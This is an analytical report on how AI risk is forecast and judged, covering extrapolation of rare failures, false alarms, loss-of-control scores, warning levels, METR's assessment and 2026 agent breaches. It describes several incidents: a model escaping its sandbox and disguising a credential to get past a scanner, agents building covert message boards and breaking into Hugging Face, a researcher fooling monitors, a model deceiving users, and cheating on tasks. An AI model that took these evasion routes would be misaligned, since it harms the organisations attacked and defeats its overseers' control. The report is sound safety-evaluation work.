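Here is a simplified example with two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. Making the query ten times as rare therefore reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. On the straight-line assumption, each further factor of ten reduces it by the same proportion, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the bad output about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

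Jones and colleagues tried forecasting rare behaviour from small tests, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, tested Claude models on between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the worse kind of error for safety, and the method produced them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

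The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, then the other 28 percent must have been off by a typical factor of more than 3,000. In most of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since they differed by less than 0.02 on average.

The method also worked on a crude test of misaligned actions. The researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. A model's answers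 on a questionnaire also may not match how it acts as an agent.

None of these experiments involved a real deployment. The largest used at most 1,000 times as many queries as its test, and both sets of queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

A follow-up gave worse results on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was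 too low by a factor of about 60.

The researchers trace errors like this partly to the shape of the distribution, which may curve upwards where the method assumes a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of input. In another experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary attacks could not predict the effect of the optimised ones.

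Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to leak the password. They tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked one set of models for this and found no leaks.

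For now, developers should take a forecast of trouble more seriously than a forecast of safety, because the worst query in a large deployment could easily be of a kind the test didn't include.

### Searching for failures and measuring how often they happen

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. An automated version can generate thousands of prompts, keep those that come closest to producing the bad behaviour, alter them and try again. In an afternoon, it can find a failure that a random sample of ordinary prompts would almost never trigger.

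A search that produces 50 failures in 10,000 attempts doesn't show how often users will see one, because it favoured prompts that were likely to cause failures. The 0.5 percent rate depends on how good the search was. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red-teaming finds extreme failures but doesn't show how likely they are. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find a failure too rare to come up in practice, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place.

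Researchers can sometimes search and still recover the frequency, if they keep track of how much the search has distorted the sample. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They steer a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect responses from that version, and count each harmful response x with the weight

P(x from the original model) / P(x from the unsafe version)

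Suppose that 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each harmful response was 2,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original model. The estimated rate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful responses. In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses.

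This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. It also gives the rate for only one query, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude.

Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long answer. The method concentrates its tests on each successive group, so it can estimate small probabilities from as few as 200 tests.

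They used it to measure runaway length and repetition, which waste computing power but are not dangerous in themselves. They generated their prompts mathematically as sequences of tokens, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially with the method of generation. They therefore present their results as a common standard for comparing models, not as a forecast of what users will see. A failure rate always refers to some collection of inputs, so a developer who publishes one without describing the inputs has left out information needed to interpret it.

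OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations with a new model, so it tests the inputs that matter most for a chatbot. But like any ordinary sample, it can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, and OpenAI relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for dangers that rare.

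Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing the most serious failures can be dangerous even during a test, which is one reason they prefer to extrapolate from near-failures. The breaches of 2026 support this warning, since the models that reached real companies were undergoing hacking tests at the time.

### False alarms

When a test does produce a warning, evaluators face the opposite question, which is how likely the warning is to be right. Suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

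| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous, which is about 15 percent. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models are so much more common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the dangerous ones it catches. If 20 percent of all models were dangerous, 69 percent of flagged models would be dangerous. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, so evaluators who agree about a test's accuracy can reasonably disagree about how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous.

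A 15 percent chance that a flagged model is dangerous justifies a closer look and probably a delay, but not a public claim that the model is dangerous. The result for unflagged models is more reassuring, since only 2 in 884 are dangerous, but this figure assumes that the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models. It may catch fewer if they can recognise the test.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that checks every action of a running agent, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose ten actions in a million are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The nine real cases will be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms.

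A second sign can help a great deal. The calculation is easiest with odds. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely from a dangerous model (90 percent against 10 percent), so it multiplies the odds by nine:

1/49 × 9 = 9/49, or about 15 percent

If a second test is equally accurate and independent of the first, its flag multiplies the odds by nine again:

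9/49 × 9 = 81/49, or about 62 percent

Two tests are independent here if, once we know whether a model is dangerous, the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Tests are seldom independent in practice, because whatever caused one false alarm can easily cause another. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both flag the same badly worded sentence. A confusing prompt can make a harmless model ignore an instruction and then give a muddled account of what it did, which looks like disobedience followed by deception.

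Suppose that among models that fail the first test, half of the safe ones also fail the second, instead of one in ten, and 95 percent of the dangerous ones do. A dangerous model is then only 1.9 times as likely as a safe one to fail the second test, and a second failure raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 15 percent to 26 percent, instead of to 62 percent. Evaluators who still multiply the odds by nine will be far too confident that the model is dangerous. The same error can affect any composite score that adds signs together as if they were independent.

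A second warning sign is most useful when it can't easily be wrong for the same reason as the first. If a monitor flags a model's reasoning, a network log showing an unauthorised connection adds more evidence than a second monitor checking the same text. Rerunning the task with clearer instructions also helps, because it removes one innocent explanation, that the original instructions were unclear.

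### Conditions that the test leaves out

All these calculations assume that the test includes the circumstances in which a model would misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has access to a company's payment system, and evaluators never give it that access during testing. Its failure rate in the test is zero, so the result is certain to be clean whether they do a hundred runs or a hundred million. More runs would still lower the bound they get from the rule of three, but that bound would apply only to the model without access to payments.

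Extrapolation doesn't solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum note that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. They also prove that two collections of inputs can be very similar by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment is large enough.

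Real use often involves conditions that were missing from the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users will try a more capable model on new kinds of work. OpenAI similarly warns that past conversations may not represent what people do after a new tool is released or the product changes significantly. Replaying the most recent conversations reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because they also took place before the change.

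Evaluators can add conditions, such as new tools, longer tasks or signs that nobody is watching, but they have to think of each one. With the password-locked models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, a tester without the password could have sent many more prompts and still seen the same low scores. Fine-tuning worked without the password because it changed the model rather than sampling from it again.

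## Combining several signs into one judgement

Harm needs ability, inclination and opportunity together, so one sign on its own can't show that a model is dangerous.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a single sign can mislead. Leading models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on tests of how well they understood their own situation, including whether a monitoring program was running. That score looks worrying on its own, but the same models averaged only 0.21 on sabotaging a monitor and 0.18 on hiding their abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the better models at recognising its situation but was much less inclined than Gemini 3 Pro to act against the people overseeing it.

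Evaluators try to combine signs by calculating a score, assigning a warning level, or asking experts to weigh all the evidence and argue for a conclusion.

### A score for loss of control

Huang and colleagues borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct tends to occur when someone has a motive, is able to act on it and faces weak control. They divide these three factors into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 tasks.

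| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | Choose between an AI and an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, hacking, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Write code that exploits a software flaw |
| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Explain to a monitor why a script was deleted |

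Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. The researchers average the tasks to get a score for each aspect, and average the aspects to get a score for each factor. They then multiply the three factors:

LoC = M × C × E

LoC stands for loss of control. If any of the three factors is close to zero, the product is too, which reflects the researchers' view that all three are necessary.

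The tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and they exaggerate how much the models differ. A model that scored 0.39 on every factor would get 0.06 overall, and one that scored 0.55 would get 0.17, so moderate differences in the factors can almost triple the overall score.

Some of the tasks are questionable measures of danger. For example, a model's curiosity score rises when it asks what the user meant by an ambiguous request. Most users would want it to ask, and unclear instructions may explain much of the misbehaviour that evaluators have recorded.

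Averaging within a factor can also hide an extreme result. A model that scores 0.9 on power-seeking and 0.1 on each of the other four motives has an M of 0.26, the same as a model that scores 0.26 on all five. The first model is probably more worrying.

### Multiplying and adding

The choice between multiplying and adding can reverse a ranking. Take two imaginary models:

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Average | Product |
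|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

By the average, A is more dangerous. By the product, B is, because A's weak motive cancels out most of its ability.

Multiplying makes sense if a model acting on its own would need every factor to cause harm. But a criminal who gets hold of model A can supply the motive. Setting the motive factor, M, to 1 for both models gives A a score of 0.81 and B a score of 0.25. This is why Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers judge a model by its capabilities and assume the worst about its use.

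Multiplying also makes the result very sensitive to an error in the lowest score. Suppose model A recognised the motive tests and behaved well in them, and its true motive score is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Its product triples to 0.243, well above B's, while its average rises only from 0.63 to 0.70. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because motive is usually the hardest of the three factors to measure.

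The evasion factor, E, measures how well a model can escape a monitor's notice, which matters only if there is a monitor. In the breaches of summer 2026, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, so even an agent that was bad at hiding its actions could do harm. When there is no real-time monitoring, a developer should set E close to 1 regardless of the model's score.

### Testing the score's predictions

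Real loss of control is too dangerous to stage, so Huang and colleagues compared their score with failures in a simulation. They wrote 20 scenarios, five in each of four areas: a model changing itself in unauthorised ways, attacking rival programs, pursuing a hidden aim, and working with other AI systems to get round restrictions. Each scenario had 20 variations, for a total of 400 test cases.

In one scenario, a model has to compare a conventional algorithm with an AI agent, and the conventional algorithm does better. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, acts as the monitor. The model fails if it secretly rewrites the results to favour the AI agent without GPT-4.1 noticing. A harmful action that GPT-4.1 catches doesn't count as a failure.

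Across the 13 main models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. This is a strong result, but 13 is a small number. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which is 1.22 for a correlation of 0.84. With n models, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.32 here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. The score might therefore be an excellent guide to how models rank in the simulation or only a moderate one. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, and five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

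The researchers also tested whether the score could predict which scenarios a given model would fail. For each scenario, they multiplied only the model's scores for the aspects that scenario involves. For the scenario about rewritten results, for instance, they multiplied its scores for bias in favour of AI, autonomy and deception. The correlation was 0.57 across all 260 pairs of a model and a scenario, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four areas.

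Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Some of the rest is noise, because each failure rate comes from only 20 cases. A model with a true rate of 30 percent would often fail 20 or 40 percent of them by chance. Even so, a developer checking whether one model is safe for one kind of work would learn much less from this score than the 0.84 suggests.

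Huang and colleagues say that their score has "prospective predictive validity". The score usefully predicted the results of long, expensive simulations from shorter, cheaper tests. But they ran the tests and the simulations on the same models, rather than making a forecast and waiting for events, and they wrote the simulation scenarios by combining the aspects that make up the score. For example, one task in the score measures whether a model can talk its way past a monitor after deleting a script. One scenario tests whether a model will kill a competing program and justify this to a monitor, so a model that does well on the task has already done part of what the scenario requires.

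Some of the prompts also pushed models towards the harmful action. In one scenario, a model had to analyse malicious software and then destroy it, but its standing instructions were to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder first. A model that did so was following an instruction, so its failure is stronger evidence of harmful compliance than of a motive of its own.

A better test would have another team write the scenarios, or would compare the scores with real incidents. The second option isn't possible yet, because none of the 13 models was among those that broke into real organisations in 2026. The researchers also don't report whether a plain average, or one factor alone, would have predicted failures as well as the product does. Without those results, the correlation of 0.84 is little evidence for multiplying the factors.

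The scores for separate aspects may be more useful than the total, and a developer can use them without calculating it. Huang and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, which failed 32 percent of the cases, and trained it only on the three motives where it had scored above 0.3. Its failure rate fell to 25 percent. Training on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but lowered the model's general benchmark performance by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the targeted training. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at reduced the original failure rate by only two points. Combining the targeted training with the better-informed monitor brought the rate down to 22 percent.

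### Warning levels

A score such as 0.17 means little to a minister or a company board. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale of warning levels instead, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out in February 2026. The scale uses their seven indicators of loss of control and is modelled partly on the UK's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
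| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems actively undermine safety mechanisms |
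| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, attempts at correction fail, and harm occurs at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved beyond the test environment into real systems, and that all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

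The schema's wording could support a higher level. The August commentary counts three indicators for the agent that used fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's tests: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which seems to be strategic concealment, another Level 4 criterion. The commentary counts two indicators for the attack on Hugging Face, which is a criterion for Level 3.

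Whether these cases reach the higher levels depends on how one reads the punctuation. The criteria for Level 4 are separated by semicolons, with "and/or" before the last part. If a case must meet every criterion in the main list, the British case falls short, because such incidents were not widespread and the AI Security Institute found no resulting harm. If one criterion is enough, the case is at Level 4.

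The word "production" is just as hard to apply. The agents were being tested, but the systems and people they acted on were real. A strict reader could call these controlled evaluations and assign Level 1, although the evaluators had lost control of them. So a careful analyst could defend any level from 1 to 4. The institute's choice of 2 is reasonable as an overall judgement, since the agents were trying to finish assigned tasks and the known damage was limited. But the schema alone didn't determine that level, because the analysts had to judge which of its criteria to apply.

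Counting indicators can also mislead because the indicators overlap. An agent that creates a false identity to win someone's approval can trigger three indicators with one act (deception, manipulation and use of an unauthorised account). A more dangerous act, such as quietly copying its own weights to an outside server, might trigger only one or two.

Very different events can also get the same level on the scale. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, an isolated production incident that was enough for Level 2. A year later, agents had broken into several organisations, and the institute assessed those events as Level 2 too.

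A warning level is most useful if each step triggers a response, as a terrorism threat level helps guards decide how many bags to search. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intended their levels to work this way but left the practical measures to later publications. They also warn that the systems may already be deployed at scale by Level 4. An organisation using the schema would therefore need to decide what it will do at Levels 2 and 3, where the criteria are most open to argument.

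### Means, motive and opportunity

A panel of experts can consider details that a formula or table leaves out, such as why a test failed or how good a company's monitors are. The most ambitious example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

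METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

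To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident on two scales, one for how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and one for how much it had done to avoid detection. On long tasks, the agent had cheated in at least 16 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed.

METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Wanting to finish a task is a weaker motive than wanting long-term power, but it may be enough to lead to a rogue deployment, since an agent could start one to get more computing power for its task.

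In judging motive, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, while Huang and colleagues' score depends heavily on such tests. METR's choice avoids the problem of contrived scenarios, but it makes the assessment depend on which incidents the companies had noticed and were willing to share.

METR assessed opportunity by examining the companies' safeguards. The best models still needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors could read it. The monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, though some monitors were better than others.

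According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude and trying to beat the monitors. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't read his notes the way they can read a model's reasoning, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they could have.

METR concluded from all this that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

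The word "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, and other experts might have weighed the evidence differently. But readers can see which parts of the argument the conclusion depends on. One is the monitors' access to written reasoning, which became less dependable when monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra.

### How METR's forecast held up

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's reconstruction, cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents built a communication channel out of public text-sharing and file-sharing sites, which let them continue from one temporary session to the next.

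This fits the direction of the forecast, because agents that can continue across sessions are harder to stop by ending a single session. It also fits METR's finding that the agents in all the summer's cases seemed focused on completing their assigned task, with no broader goal.

But the events don't show that agents had become robust in the sense METR meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it, and the UK AI Security Institute stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm. No agent is known to have survived a determined attempt to shut it down. It is also debatable whether these were rogue deployments, because people had started the agents on purpose, though they hadn't authorised the attack.

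METR's forecast is hard to score because it gave no probability, date or measure of robustness, so almost any worsening could count as confirming it. A more testable version might have given the probability that, by the end of the year, an agent would keep running for 24 hours after its developer tried to stop it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the whole assessment in late 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

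Anthropic's fourth breach happened in January, before METR's assessment began, but the company didn't find it until August, which shows how much the first assessment could have missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found while preparing material to share with METR.

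The breach supports METR's conclusion, since it shows an agent overstepping its limits and nobody noticing for months. But METR reached that conclusion without knowing about the breach, which is some of the strongest evidence for it. If Anthropic had found the breach earlier, METR could have included it among its incidents. Huang and colleagues' score would still have been the same for every model, because it includes only test results.

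METR also discloses how the arrangement affected its report. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Companies could redact non-public details, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, METR did not need the companies' approval for the final report, and it describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

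A reader therefore gets one judgement about four companies and can't tell which had the weakest monitors. That may be a reasonable concession in return for access that no outsider had been given before, but it makes the report less useful to anyone deciding how much to trust a particular company.

### When a company assesses itself

Developers also make overall judgements about their own models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and that it has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

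Setting out the claims separately lets a critic dispute one without disputing the rest. It also shows how Anthropic combines evidence. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone would justify calling such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

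Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, provided they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would directly weaken the alignment tests, and also the lessons from earlier models if they had seemed safe partly because they recognised their tests too. Because the argument is qualitative, nobody can calculate how much weaker the conclusion would be.

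The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence of safety when the question is whether models like it can be trusted.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia links the change to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in tests, where it misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get round the limits of test environments and, when several agents shared a workspace, shut down a competitor.

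A company that raises its own risk rating is acting against its commercial interest, which makes the change more credible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these risk reports but came to value them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he notes that Anthropic revealed a good deal it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His favourable view assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

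Outside reviewers can test that assumption only if they have enough access. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed before publication.

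thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. That is mild reassurance. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find a gap in its reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover an incident that the company missed or a monitor that doesn't work.

METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on automated research, suggest that such scrutiny is useful. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's review of the August report, for which METR also had extensive internal data, questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold.

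Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do their review before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

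## Two OpenAI cases from 2026: a warning acted on and warnings missed

OpenAI noticed worrying behaviour in its agents twice in the spring and early summer of 2026. In one case, it paused the model and rebuilt the safeguards before letting staff use the model again. In the other, staff saw several warning signs over about six weeks, but the tests continued. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

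### The long-running model

The first case involved an internal general-purpose model OpenAI had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a mathematical conjecture, a result OpenAI announced in about May. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use then revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had not shown.

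In one failure, the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could make the contribution to a public code site. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post results on the site. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest.

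In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem but that their solutions were private. It tried to get them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It stated this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

The earlier tests missed these failures mainly because OpenAI had built them for models that worked for shorter periods. Previous models usually gave up when they reached the limits of a sandbox. Persistence can greatly increase the risk of escape. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a model that stops after 5 attempts will get out about 5 percent of the time, but one that makes 100 attempts will get out 63 percent of the time. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during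 long runs. And many of its controls checked one action at a time, so a sequence could pass at every step even if nobody would have approved it as a whole.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

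Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines under its user's name. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines, which it had no good reason to do. "Low severity" fairly describes the damage, but moving between machines without permission is also part of many break-ins, so the safeguards had missed a precursor of something worse.

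OpenAI restored access for internal use only, with continued monitoring. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI gives no figures for missed actions or false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how well the new system works. One weakness is that the user who decides whether to resume a paused session also wants the work finished. Still, OpenAI was right to pause the model, because a pause did little harm and staff had already seen it escape its sandbox.

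### From notes on a server to a break-in

In May and June, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train several new research models that it did not intend to release. One, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents in these training runs had no internet access and were supposed to work separately. But they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other and reach the internet.

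The attack began during ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their best.

The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Lead times run to the early hours of 11 July, when the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

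| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What they concluded | What they did | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails | No one that OpenAI mentions | – | – | 64 days |
| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes on the server asking one another for files, which grow into a message board | No one that OpenAI mentions | – | – | About 60 days |
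| Late May | Agents use the board and get forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not stated | Not stated | About 46 days |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network, a day after they took control of the server | Security responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 days |
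| 5 July | The server has failed, and it contains an unauthorised account and altered settings | Incident responders | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the server | Rebuilt the server, removed shared credentials, blocked the known flaw; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new board | No one that OpenAI mentions | – | – | 3 days |
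| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board | No one that OpenAI mentions | – | – | 19 hours |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It was under attack | Cut off the agents' access on 13 July | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the breach | OpenAI | Its own data might be affected | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July | 5 days late |
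| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI's security staff | An ExploitGym run was responsible; they saw no link to Hugging Face yet | Began stopping the runs | 8 days late |
| 20 July | Credentials from the investigation match those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same attack | OpenAI blocked the benchmark and began wider containment | 9 days late |

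OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role to the public on 21 July.

These lead times depend on which harm one counts. On 26 May, agents used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create material on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but using someone else's credentials to write to an outside service is still an incident. The notes of 12 May came two weeks before it, while the late-May observation gave little or no warning. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, on 9 July, two days before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's own systems.

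Once under way, the attack left little time to respond. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several of the company's computing clusters. They ran code on a total of 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI responded quickly by human standards on 19 July. Its security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

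### Why the tests continued

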